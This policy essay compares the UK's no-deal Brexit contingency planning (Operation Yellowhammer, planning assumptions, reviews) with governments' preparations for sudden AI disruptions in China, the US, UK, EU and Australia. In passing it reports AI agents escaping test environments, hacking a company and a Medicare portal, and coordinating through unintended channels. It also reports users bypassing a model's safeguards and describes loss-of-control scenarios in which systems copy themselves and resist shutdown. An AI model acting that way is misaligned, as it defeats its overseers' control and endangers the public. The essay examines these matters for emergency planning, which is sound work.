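# What no-deal Brexit planning shows about preparing for sudden AI disruptions

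## Background: no-deal planning and sudden AI disruption

The United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union in June 2016 and left in January 2020. For much of the time between, its government prepared for the possibility that the two sides would fail to agree terms, known as "no deal". The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, defined no deal in *Contingency preparations for exiting the EU with no deal* (2019) as the UK becoming a "third country" (the EU's term for a non-member) with no withdrawal agreement and no framework for a future relationship. The UK eventually left with an agreement, after departments had spent at least £4.4 billion preparing for exit with or without a deal.

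Governments face a similar problem with artificial intelligence. An AI system could fail, be used by a criminal, or escape its operators' control faster than ordinary policymaking can respond, and people disagree about how likely this is. The British state spent years preparing for a no-deal Brexit, another abrupt and disputed prospect, and auditors and officials recorded how the work went.

### What no deal would have changed

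Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union lets a member state leave by giving notice. The EU's treaties cease to apply to that state two years later, unless a withdrawal agreement has already taken effect or it and all the other member states agree to an extension. No deal would therefore happen by default unless the UK government, the EU and the House of Commons agreed on an alternative by the deadline.

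The withdrawal agreement also contained a transition period, during which existing rules on trade and travel would continue while people adjusted. Without the agreement there would be no transition. The Bar Council, the barristers' professional body, warned in *The Impact of 'No Deal'* (2017) that EU legal rights would "disappear overnight", and used the image of falling over a cliff-edge.

The UK in Changing Europe's *No Deal Brexit* (2019), a report by a group of academics, explained that an Act of 2018 had copied EU law into UK law, so most rules inside the country would have stayed the same after a no-deal exit. But everything that depended on the EU's cooperation would have lapsed, because Parliament could not legislate for officials abroad, such as French customs officers. British accountants would have lost their right to practise in the EU, and British tourists in Spain could no longer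 have used their health insurance cards.

The UK Government's *Government Response to the Humble Address Motion* (2019) gives the clearest picture of how this would have worked in practice. It contains the planning assumptions that ministers published after the Commons voted to demand them. A planning assumption is an agreed statement of what will happen in an emergency, which all departments plan against. The assumptions were that France would apply full customs controls from the first day. Between 50% and 85% of lorries on the short Channel crossings might not have the right papers, and they would fill the French ports and cut traffic to 40–60% of its normal level within a day. Travellers would face extra immigration checks. Transfers of personal data from the EU would lose their general legal basis, and a decision to restore it could take years. Medicine supplies would suffer mainly because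 of the lorry delays, since three-quarters of medicines came by the same short crossings and many could not be delayed or stored for long.

These figures described a reasonable worst case, a severe but plausible scenario that planners use to decide how much to prepare for. Michael Gove, the minister in charge of no-deal preparation, insisted in a covering letter that they were not a prediction. Nobody had a good prediction. The National Audit Office called the precise impacts "possibly unknowable" because they depended on how other governments, firms and citizens responded. The academics at UK in a Changing Europe, who could find no historical precedent, had more confidence in their estimate of national income ten years ahead than in any forecast for the first two weeks.

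### The dates

The government did almost no planning for a vote to leave before the referendum of 23 June 2016. According to the National Audit Office's *Learning for government from EU Exit preparations* (2020), ministers had decided that such contingency planning was not appropriate, apart from some work on the financial markets. The government triggered Article 50 on 29 March 2017, which set the exit for 29 March 2019.

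On 21 March 2019, eight days before the UK was due to leave, the UK and the EU agreed to postpone the exit to 12 April. On 10 April, two days before the new date, they postponed it again, to 31 October. Theresa May announced her resignation as prime minister in May, and Boris Johnson, who was willing to leave without a deal, took over on 24 July. He reached a new agreement with the EU on 17 October, but the Commons rejected his timetable for passing it into law, and on 28 October he accepted a further extension to 31 January 2020. Three times, civil servants came within days of a possible no-deal exit before learning that it would not happen then.

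Johnson won a general election on 12 December, Parliament passed the agreement in January, and the UK left on 31 January 2020. The transition ran until 11pm on 31 December 2020. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had explained that the UK would then leave the single market and customs union whether or not it had a trade agreement with the EU. In 2020, people often used "no deal" to mean a failure of the trade talks, which was a milder prospect than the no deal of 2019.

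### The bodies and Operation Yellowhammer

Five parts of government matter most to the story.

- The Department for Exiting the European Union (DExEU) was the ministry, new in July 2016, that oversaw the negotiations and coordinated preparations across some 310 strands of work.
- The Civil Contingencies Secretariat (CCS) was the small Cabinet Office unit, with 94 posts in early 2019, that ran national emergency planning. The government has since split it in two, as its last director confirmed in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 22 June 2023* (2023).
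- The Treasury, the finance ministry, approved and shared out the money.
- The XO Committee, short for EU Exit Operations, was a committee of ministers under Gove's chairmanship. Johnson's government launched it in July 2019, and it drove no-deal preparation from August, with daily meetings.
- Local resilience forums bring together the police, councils and other emergency responders of an area to plan. England and Wales had 42 of them, and Scotland and Northern Ireland had equivalents.

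CCS began contingency planning for no deal in June 2018 under the code name Operation Yellowhammer. DExEU dealt with lasting solutions, such as new laws and computer systems, while Yellowhammer covered only the severe short-term disruption that would remain. Its scope grew whenever a lasting solution ran late. In the National Audit Office's example of medicines, changing the regulations so that a pharmacist could dispense an alternative drug fell on the DExEU side, while Yellowhammer covered finding extra ferry space in the first weeks and deciding which goods should have it.

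The operation covered 12 areas of risk, each under a lead department that had to define the risks, set the assumptions and write the plans.

| Area of risk | Lead department |
|---|---|
| Transport systems | Department for Transport |
| People crossing borders | Border Delivery Group |
| Key goods crossing borders | Border Delivery Group |
| Healthcare services | Department of Health and Social Care |
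| Energy and other critical industries | Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy |
| Food and water supplies | Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs |
| UK nationals in the EU | Foreign and Commonwealth Office |
| Law enforcement | Home Office |
| Banking and finance | Treasury |
| Northern Ireland | Northern Ireland Office |
| Overseas Territories and Crown Dependencies, including Gibraltar | Foreign and Commonwealth Office |
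| National security | Cabinet Office |

Legal questions, communications and data cut across all twelve. Most of the entries would have been familiar to any emergency planner, and CCS drew on existing plans for traffic, public disorder and broken supply chains. The timing was new, because British emergencies are usually local or single events, whereas no deal could have set off many incidents across the country at once or in quick succession.

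### What counts as a sudden AI disruption

A sudden AI disruption is harm from an AI system's failure, misuse, withdrawal or uncontrolled action that develops faster than ordinary policy can respond. The term also covers economic change that comes too fast for the usual remedies, even if every system is working as its makers intended. These types of disruption would involve different departments and give them different amounts of time to act.

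The mildest disruption discussed here, and the only one known to happen regularly, is the failure or withdrawal of a widely used model. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the morning of 3 September 2026. *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, added Google's Gemini to the list and reported that the problems at Anthropic, Claude's developer, lasted just under three hours. Its reporter noted with some surprise that the world had not stopped.

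Days with a surge in complaints about AI services are becoming more common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reported figures from Ookla, which collects users' complaints about online services. Ookla counted the days on which one of four AI services drew more than ten times its median number of complaints. There were six in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Some of the rise may only reflect growth in users, because Ookla used each service's median over the whole period, which makes a growing service look worse towards the end. A court order or a developer's decision to pull a model would leave users without the service for much longer than an afternoon.

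The best-known examples of deliberate misuse and loss of control are still hypothetical scenarios. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three of them. In the two misuse scenarios, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model (the learned numbers that make it work), or users get around a public model's safeguards and use it to develop biological weapons. The third is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. A developer under competitive pressure lets a new model do much of its research, progress speeds up tenfold, and the resulting systems can copy themselves and resist being shut down.

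The study is about national security and does not cover abrupt economic change. For example, a model might let firms automate most of one large occupation, such as customer support, within a few months, so that benefit claims arrive faster than officials can process them.

Wasil and colleagues require only that a scenario be plausible. They suspect that researchers may not agree on the danger until an emergency is close, and they think it unwise to wait for agreement. Yellowhammer's planners were in much the same position, but they had the large advantage of knowing when their emergency would begin, although the date kept changing.

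### The evidence and its limits

The main outside source is the National Audit Office, which published 28 reports on exit preparations by September 2020. They range from reviews of spending and of the border to short investigations of single projects, such as the contracts for extra ferries. They are valuable because the auditors wrote most of them during the preparations, before anyone knew the outcome. In the report that draws the 28 together, the auditors did not evaluate whether the preparations were reasonable or give a verdict on value for money. The Public Accounts Committee's *Whitehall preparations for EU Exit* (2020) gives a parliamentary view from the end of that year.

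The internal sources are three reviews that officials wrote for each other in late 2019. They are public because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the statutory investigation into the pandemic, gathered them as evidence on how well the country had prepared for emergencies and put them on its website. The Inquiry also took and published a statement from the official who directed CCS from 2016 to 2020 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023).

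CCS wrote its review of Yellowhammer, Cabinet Office (2023), in three weeks in November 2019, but the review was not released until 2023. The team used questionnaires, workshops and interviews with senior managers to look for fixes that departments could make before the next deadline in January. The review shows signs of haste in places. CCS described it as drawing on every department, but the annex of written returns has no entry for the Department for Transport, which led one of the 12 risk areas, or for the Scottish and Welsh governments. They may have contributed in the workshops.

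The Cabinet Secretariat's *XO Lessons Learned Review* (2023) draws on 37 interviews and two workshops, which gathered the views of about 90 people, nearly all of them inside government. Its finding that daily meetings left the country better prepared is the opinion of participants, with no comparison to test it. The third document, the Cabinet Secretariat's *Lessons Learned from No Deal Planning* (2019), covers five weak spots that the Secretariat had observed from the centre: borders, economic support for regions and sectors, replacement of EU funding, the movement of staff, and the dashboard that tracked progress. The Secretariat chose these five because each revealed a problem that would outlast Brexit, so the list is not a balanced account of how the whole effort performed. The document also quotes an earlier lessons exercise, from July 2019, that had reached much the same conclusions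 about unclear leadership.

The criticisms in all three reviews deserve more weight than the praise. Officials were reviewing their own work and may have flattered it, and each review includes praise at or near the start. But the reviews were confidential, and their readers needed to run the same operation again within weeks, so the writers had a strong reason to be frank about faults.

None of these sources can show whether the plans would have worked. Yellowhammer's operation centres were staffed and working in shifts when the government stood them down on 28 October 2019, three days before the deadline. Reviewers could infer some failures in advance, judging, for example, that a full response would have run short of the liaison officers who linked departments. It remains a guess whether lorries would have queued for two days or medicine stocks would have lasted. The end of the transition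 did not test the plans either, because by then the UK and the EU had a trade agreement and the government had planned to phase in its own import controls between January and July 2021. Covid-19, which reached Britain as the UK was leaving, came closest to a trial, but witnesses at the inquiry disagreed about whether the no-deal work had helped or got in the way.

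## What governments have in place for AI emergencies

In December 2026, governments' planning for AI emergencies was much less advanced than Operation Yellowhammer's planning for a no-deal Brexit had been. China had added AI to the hazards in its national emergency plan and issued guidance to companies on handling incidents. The United States had no federal plan for responding to a dangerous AI system, although one of its departments had caused the sudden withdrawal of two leading models. The United Kingdom had set aside money for an incident response capability, but officials were still working out what the response should be. Australia was deciding which of its existing plans should cover AI.

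For each country, a Yellowhammer planner would want to know whether a written plan exists, who can declare an emergency, who leads, what they can order others to do, and whether anyone has practised the plan.

Much of the British and American activity followed a run of incidents in the summer of 2026, which Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, described to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) were among those reporting that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had gone well beyond what their operators intended during tests. One agent used an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels nobody had meant to give them. Narayan told Parliament that following existing security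 advice and monitoring the agents properly would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. But the organisations whose systems were affected had all met their own countries' cyber security standards, so the safeguards that mattered were those of the developers, who were often in another country.

### China

On paper, China has gone furthest. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the hazards that call for mass monitoring and prevention. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, wrote in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that China is the only country with a national-level plan for an AI crisis. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this overstates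 what China has in place. Listing AI as a hazard brings it within the general emergency system, but does not give officials instructions for specific incidents, such as a model copying itself.

Companies have more to go on. In September 2025 Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cyber security standards, issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services. It sorts incidents into ten categories, which TC260 took from an existing national standard, and grades them at four levels of severity. Cyberattacks that an AI generates are covered, and so is tampering with a model. The guide then follows the four phases that China's Emergency Response Law prescribes for emergencies of every kind:

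1. **Prevention and preparedness.** The company invests in its response before anything goes wrong.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** It watches continuously for trouble, preferably with automatic checks on what goes into the model and what comes out.
3. **Response and rescue.** It acts quickly on an emergency once it has found one.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction.** It assesses how well it responded.

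The guide is for providers of AI services, but in a serious emergency much of the work would fall to hospitals, police and local officials, who would have to rely on China's general emergency system. China has used that system, "One Plan, Three Systems", to assign responsibilities and move resources in disasters since the early 2000s. It would presumably also determine who declares an AI emergency and who leads the response. This is an advantage because Beijing would not have to create a chain of command during a crisis.

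Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call the mechanisms for AI preparedness underdeveloped. They point out that most of China's AI rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security failures, and that the documents that mention catastrophe are not binding. They want regulators to require "frontier safety policies", in which a developer commits in advance to specific safety measures if its models reach certain dangerous capabilities. Their proposal is mainly about the first two phases, and in their own analogy it is closer to making buildings fire-resistant than to adding fire escapes. They say less about the response itself. They suggest that developers could suspend access to a dangerous model, companies that rent out computing power could cut it off from hardware, and experts the authorities had already vetted could help with repairs. They would also like companies and agencies to rehearse.

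Chinese authorities got some practice in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread rapidly through the country's technology companies and local governments. China's national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand its users and delete emails or core production data. Central regulators moved quickly to restrict it at government agencies and state-owned enterprises, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor their agents and be ready to shut them down. Those agencies and enterprises already answer to the state, so limiting their use of an agent is much easier than containing a system that has spread beyond them.

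### The United States: plans and lead bodies

The closest thing the United States has to an AI emergency plan is its plan for cyberattacks, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan. It dates from 2016, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a draft update in December 2024. Matthews reported in Newsweek (*US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*) that the draft's severity scale runs from level zero, or white, for an insignificant or unconfirmed incident, to level five, or black, for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives.

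An AI system's attack on the power grid would fit on this scale. Other emergencies would be harder to classify. Grundy and Sadler give the example of a model that guides someone through making a biological weapon, where nobody has broken into, altered or disabled a computer system.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to build AI into existing doctrine on incident response. It gave the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The work covers standards, response frameworks and "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that response teams carry to an incident.

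Ten months later, NIST was still defining its terms. At a workshop in May 2026, M. S. Raunak of NIST and Peter Cihon of CAISI presented slides called *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space". They separated attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data, from harm that an uncompromised AI system causes through misuse or malfunction. NIST would update its existing cybersecurity guidance to handle attacks, and write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction, particularly on national security and public safety. Raunak and Cihon also asked the audience whether the existing guidance was already sufficient and whether AI incidents were really any different.

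NIST intended the workshop to inform both pieces of guidance. They should help incident response teams, but neither would settle who leads the federal response. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, notes that California, New York and the EU now require developers to report incidents, but that no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

President Trump added to these arrangements in June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). According to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury, in which AI companies and infrastructure operators volunteer to help find software flaws and distribute patches. It also creates a category of "covered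 frontier models" with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models belong in it, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The same article reported doubts about the choice of the Treasury, which specialises in neither AI nor cybersecurity. These parts of the order aim to prevent attacks, so they would be of limited use once an emergency had begun.

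The most developed proposal for a lead body came before the summer's incidents, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025). CNAS argued that technical knowledge of advanced AI sits in a handful of companies while the government is playing catch-up. It recommended that:

- CAISI should become the government's centre of technical expertise and its lead agency for AI risks, with enough money to do the job;
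- the National Security Council and the White House science office should jointly run a working group on AI and national security;
- officials should write contingency plans for particular risk scenarios, so that they can act faster if one occurs;
- CISA should update its incident playbooks with the help of AI companies, and the government should hold regular exercises and review each incident afterwards.

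The contingency plans are the part that most resembles Yellowhammer. The leadership is less clear. CAISI would know most about the technology, but the White House working group would more naturally have the power to make other departments cooperate. A department facing an emergency would need to know which of them to call. CNAS also wrote its plan before the executive order gave significant roles to the Treasury and the National Security Agency. Anyone adopting the plan now would have to persuade them to give up some of those roles, or at least to accept CAISI's lead.

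### The United States: powers to stop a model

The US government has shown that it can take a model out of use at short notice. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's explanation, reported in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards and make it find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

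This was itself a sudden AI disruption, caused by a government order about foreigners. An emergency plan would have needed to anticipate that such an order would also shut off the models at home.

Several politicians want a power designed for AI emergencies. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Under the bill, developers would have to build in a "kill switch" or pay up to $2 million a day, and a company that defied a shutdown order could face penalties of $20 million a day. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, would decide which companies, models and incidents the rules covered.

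Anthropic has drafted its own AI safety bill. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* that it would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and that in effect the Commerce Department alone could stop a model.

In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. Its emergency power would cover models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to a press release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Beyer was still asking experts to comment on the forthcoming text. The day before the outline came out, California's governor published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to improve itself, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI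 Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on an AI risk management blog.

| Power | Who would use it | When | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department | In June 2026, after a report that users could bypass a model's safeguards | Existing power; Commerce used it and lifted the controls within the month |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Introduced in July 2026 |
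| Anthropic's proposed bill | Commerce Department | 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage at stake | Company's proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | "Serious and immediate danger" | Outline, November 2026 |
| California's recommendations | State government | An emergency | Governor-elect intends to start work with the legislature in January |

The Bureau of AI objects that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement, so whoever holds the power will have to decide under pressure what counts. The objection is fair, but a numerical threshold would not remove the difficulty. If the threshold were fifty deaths, officials acting before those deaths occurred would have to rely on a forecast, and they could argue about the forecast for as long as about the word "danger".

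The blog also warns that a shutdown power exists only on paper if nobody has tested the procedure or worked out which other systems depend on the model. The kill-switch requirement in Lieu and Moran's bill would deal with the company's side of a shutdown, but hospitals, banks and government offices that had built their work around the model would need their own plans.

### The United Kingdom

In October 2026 the British government was still deciding how it would respond to a serious incident involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) were looking into this. It warned that such an incident could develop faster and spread wider than the major incidents governments are designed to handle, and that Britain would need new expertise and capabilities. A month earlier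 Narayan had told Parliament that the government would build a response capability for agent incidents, one of two programmes sharing £115 million. A National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December.

The sources only partly answer the question of who leads. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would work with AISI and the NCSC on ways to contain agent incidents, while the security minister, Dan Jarvis, would run a separate cross-government programme against cyberattacks. Narayan has a seat at the cabinet table, as he noted in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

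The committee is comparable to the XO Committee and has a more senior chair. But XO had one job and a deadline, whereas Burnham wants his committee both to unlock the opportunities of AI and to manage it safely. With such a broad remit, it could easily put off response plans until something goes wrong.

AISI would be the obvious source of technical advice in an emergency. It has over a hundred technical specialists, who test the most advanced models and work with developers to make them safer before release, and it briefed Burnham by letter on the growing risks before he announced the committee. It also recently had to handle an incident of its own, when it found that one of its tests had gone wrong. It stopped all the related work, investigated, and published the results.

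One weakness is AISI's access to models. According to Muncaster, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using the latest models, and AISI had only recently resumed testing them. The Cabinet Office acknowledged that testing resumed after work with the developers and the US government. If an American model caused an emergency in Britain, AISI might need the developer and the US government to cooperate before it could examine the model.

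New legal powers were also some way off. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules for services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres. Muncaster reported that the government would amend it to deal with loss of control. The Cabinet Office promised only to "explore" strengthening the Bill and to work out the detail with parliamentarians and the operators concerned. Richard Wainwright, an executive at the security company Okta, wanted ministers to consider adding kill switches, which would bring Britain closer to the powers being discussed in Washington.

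In late 2026, a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigations were continuing. He ordered an inquiry into the cause, a review of the lessons, and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. These are sensible steps for the weeks after an attack, but the government would also need a plan for who runs the first few hours, when ministers may not yet know whether AI is involved.

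### The European Union

The EU's rules put most of the work on developers. Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act, and those that do not sign must show compliance in some other way. Zhang and colleagues describe the parts relevant to emergencies. Under the code, developers must consider four kinds of catastrophic risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. They must define risk tiers based on what their models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might exceed the highest tier reached so far. They must also report serious incidents, within two days in the worst cases.

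The estimates could help emergency planners. Yellowhammer's planners had a date to work to, and a developer's forecast that its models will reach a dangerous tier next spring would give the authorities a rough substitute. The forecast would be much less reliable than the end date of an Article 50 period, because the developer has commercial reasons to be optimistic about safety and progress in AI has often surprised the people working on it. It would also help only if the authorities had a plan to prepare in the meantime.

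### Australia

The Australian Government Crisis Management Framework assigns each type of hazard a lead minister, a coordinating department and a national plan. For cyber incidents, these are the cybersecurity minister, the Department of Home Affairs and the Australian Cyber Response Plan. The government's National AI Plan says only that it is preparing for "any potential AI-related incident" and evaluating how AI harms fit within the framework.

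Grundy and Sadler think that without more specific arrangements, officials would treat an AI crisis as a cyber incident by default. The framework defines a cyber incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A model that escapes its operators and copies itself may affect none of these, at least at first. Officials might then lose time working out who should lead, invite the wrong people and use the wrong playbook. In NIST's slides, Raunak and Cihon also found that harm from misuse or malfunction needed its own guidance.

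Grundy and Sadler propose making AI an explicit category in Australia's emergency framework, with its own crisis plan. The plan would connect AI developers, safety experts and data centre operators with the National Coordination Mechanism, which the government uses to bring people together in a crisis. Most people in these groups are unfamiliar with Australia's emergency system, and Grundy and Sadler do not want them to encounter it for the first time during a crisis. The plan would list the available measures, such as restricting access to a model, rolling back a service or asking data centres to isolate a system. It would set out in advance who can authorise each measure and what would happen to essential services that rely on the AI. Australia would also have to bring the companies that supply advanced computing power clearly within its critical infrastructure laws.

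Australia's own experience only partly fits their argument. In one case Muncaster mentions, an OpenAI agent got into the country's Medicare portal, part of the public health insurance system. An intrusion into a government system is a cyber incident, so the existing plan would have applied. But Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the intrusion took months to detect and disclose. A crisis plan for AI or cyber cannot start until somebody realises there is a crisis, and here the people best placed to notice worked for a company overseas.

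### Between governments

Most serious AI emergencies would cross borders, and governments have only begun to prepare for them together. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would commit countries to four broad principles, including that developers should report incidents quickly. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

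CNAS recommended in 2025 that the United States discuss real-time incident response with other countries, including adversaries. The following September, after a summit with China, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped model for a deliberate attack by the other. To work, it would need staff on both sides who can quickly reach their own developers, and some agreement on which incidents justify using it.

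The November meeting between the US and Chinese leaders in Shenzhen added little that planners could use. According to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front*, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no mention of that agreement in the written statements after the talks.

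## Writing a worst case for an outcome people dispute

Before a government can write an emergency plan for AI, it has to decide which emergency to plan for, and people disagree about what AI will do and how soon. Officials preparing for a no-deal Brexit faced the same problem. They chose a scenario, wrote planning assumptions about its effects, got departments to agree on them, built plans from them and revised them as circumstances changed. Most of these steps went wrong in some way, and in late summer 2019 the assumptions became the subject of a public row.

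### Choosing a scenario

At first, ministers refused to choose a worst case. Within two weeks of the 2016 referendum, two of them had to defend to MPs the decision not to plan for a vote to leave, except in the financial markets.

In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Policy Developments July 2016* (2016), Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, explained why departments had not planned in detail for leaving the EU. His main worry was leaks. People had called his campaign warnings about the consequences of leaving scaremongering, and he thought voters would have seen leaked departmental papers detailing those consequences as an improper intervention. He also saw no hurry, since leaving would take years, and thought nobody could plan before seeing "the shape of the battlefield". Crispin Blunt, the committee's chair, replied that civil servants prepare for a possible change of government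 at every general election, and that none of that work leaks.

Oliver Letwin, who was preparing officials for the negotiations, had made a different argument two days earlier, in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Implications of Leaving the EU for UK's role in the World* (2016). He told MPs that a prime minister could go about leaving in many ways, so it was not a single scenario. David Cameron had resigned after the vote, and a plan written for Cameron could not have bound his successor. Blunt pointed out that Cameron had promised to stay on whatever the result.

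Letwin was right about the negotiating strategy, but his argument does not apply to the rest of the work. He told the same MPs that he had set officials to work building a team, identifying the trade barriers each industry might face, and drafting papers on the options, without prejudging the next prime minister's decisions. Officials could have started this work in the spring.

The committee called the refusal to plan "gross negligence" (Foster, 2016, *Brexit*). The National Audit Office was milder, concluding in 2020 that officials had missed an opportunity to do some of the thinking in advance. It also found that departments later shifted their effort between deal and no-deal outcomes as the odds changed. It advised making robust plans for any scenario that could reasonably occur and would have a significant impact, including those that ministers do not want.

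The Civil Contingencies Secretariat (CCS) settled the scope of Yellowhammer in June and July 2018. By August 2019 the scenario rested on several assumptions, which the UK Government later published. Britain would leave on the appointed day, the EU would be unsympathetic, and the only side agreement with an individual country would be one with Ireland on social security. Firms would be poorly prepared, and bad weather and seasonal flu might arrive at the same time. Planners thought France might step in to keep some lorries moving, but they did not count on it.

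### Writing the assumptions

Specialists and industry helped the lead departments to draft their assumptions. The most important one concerned lorries on the short Channel crossings. The Border Delivery Group, a cross-government team, was responsible for it along with the Department for Transport. The auditors set out the October 2019 version in the National Audit Office's *The UK border* (2019), with the planners' confidence in each part:

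1. France will apply customs controls to British goods from the first day, and has the buildings and computer systems to do so (high confidence).
2. Between 30% and 60% of lorries may be ready for French customs (low confidence).
3. Lorries that are not ready will run into the limited holding space at French ports, which could cut traffic to 45–65% of its normal level within a day (medium confidence).

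A driver with the right papers would therefore be stuck behind drivers without them. Ministers also approved an assumption that traffic would gradually return to normal over 12 months.

Oddly, planners had more confidence in the traffic figure than in the readiness figure it depends on. They may have thought the ports would jam at almost any plausible level of readiness. If so, the readiness figure mattered less than it seemed, and the space in French ports mattered more.

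The traffic figure described what would happen if the government took no action. This convention is sensible because, if planners had already included the benefit of extra ferries, the health department could have concluded that medicines would get through and that it did not need the ferries.

### Agreeing them and building plans

CCS wanted every department to use the same assumptions because their plans depended on one another. In August 2018 it held a workshop where lead departments tested their assumptions and looked for links between them, according to the National Audit Office. After that, the Yellowhammer Board, a regular meeting of lead departments, dealt with problems. Permanent secretaries, the top officials in each department, were due to clear the contingency plans with their ministers by the end of the year.

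The published assumptions show how departments reused one figure. The Department of Health and Social Care used the worst traffic figure, which was 40% of normal at the time, to judge the threat to medicines. The business department worked out that queues in Kent could block the Dartford crossing, east of London, and disrupt fuel supplies in the capital and the South East. Gibraltar, however, went on planning for less serious border delays than Yellowhammer assumed.

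The Department for Transport used the assumption to estimate a queue of up to 8,500 lorries. Operation Brock, the plan for holding lorries on a Kent motorway and at an airfield, had room for about 11,000. Local planners could check their arrangements against the estimate, which they could not have done with a general warning of severe delays.

The assumptions also made it easier to see where there was no plan. The Institute for Government's *Operation Yellowhammer* (2019) set each published assumption beside the government's measures for dealing with it. It found that the measures for protests and local fuel shortages were unclear, and that Britain could not on its own remedy queues of British travellers at EU passport control.

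### Revising them

Officials revised the traffic assumption twice in a year.

| Date agreed | Traffic on day one, as a share of normal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | As little as 13% | France would check all goods |
| June 2019 | 40–60% | France had built customs facilities and computer systems |
| October 2019 | 45–65%, returning to 100% over 12 months | Planners now put readiness at 30–60% of lorries; the August list implied 15–50% |

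The process worked well in the June revision. British officials could ask the ports what France had built, and they tripled their lowest estimate of traffic as a result.

Readiness was much harder to measure. The Border Delivery Group counted how many firms had registered for the identification number that traders need. HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, then automatically gave numbers to more than 88,000 firms, which took the total above 160,000 in September 2019. Those firms had not necessarily done anything to prepare, so the count no longer showed much about readiness.

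The Cabinet Secretariat criticised the whole approach in its review of December 2019. Officials had built the assumptions through slow analysis of historical data, and people the Secretariat interviewed thought nobody had tested the evidence robustly. The review called the 45–65% range static. Officials had just changed it, but between approvals every department planned on the same range, whatever firms and ports were doing. The Secretariat also found too little detail on the basis for the assumptions, so officials struggled to identify the indicators that would have made the most difference.

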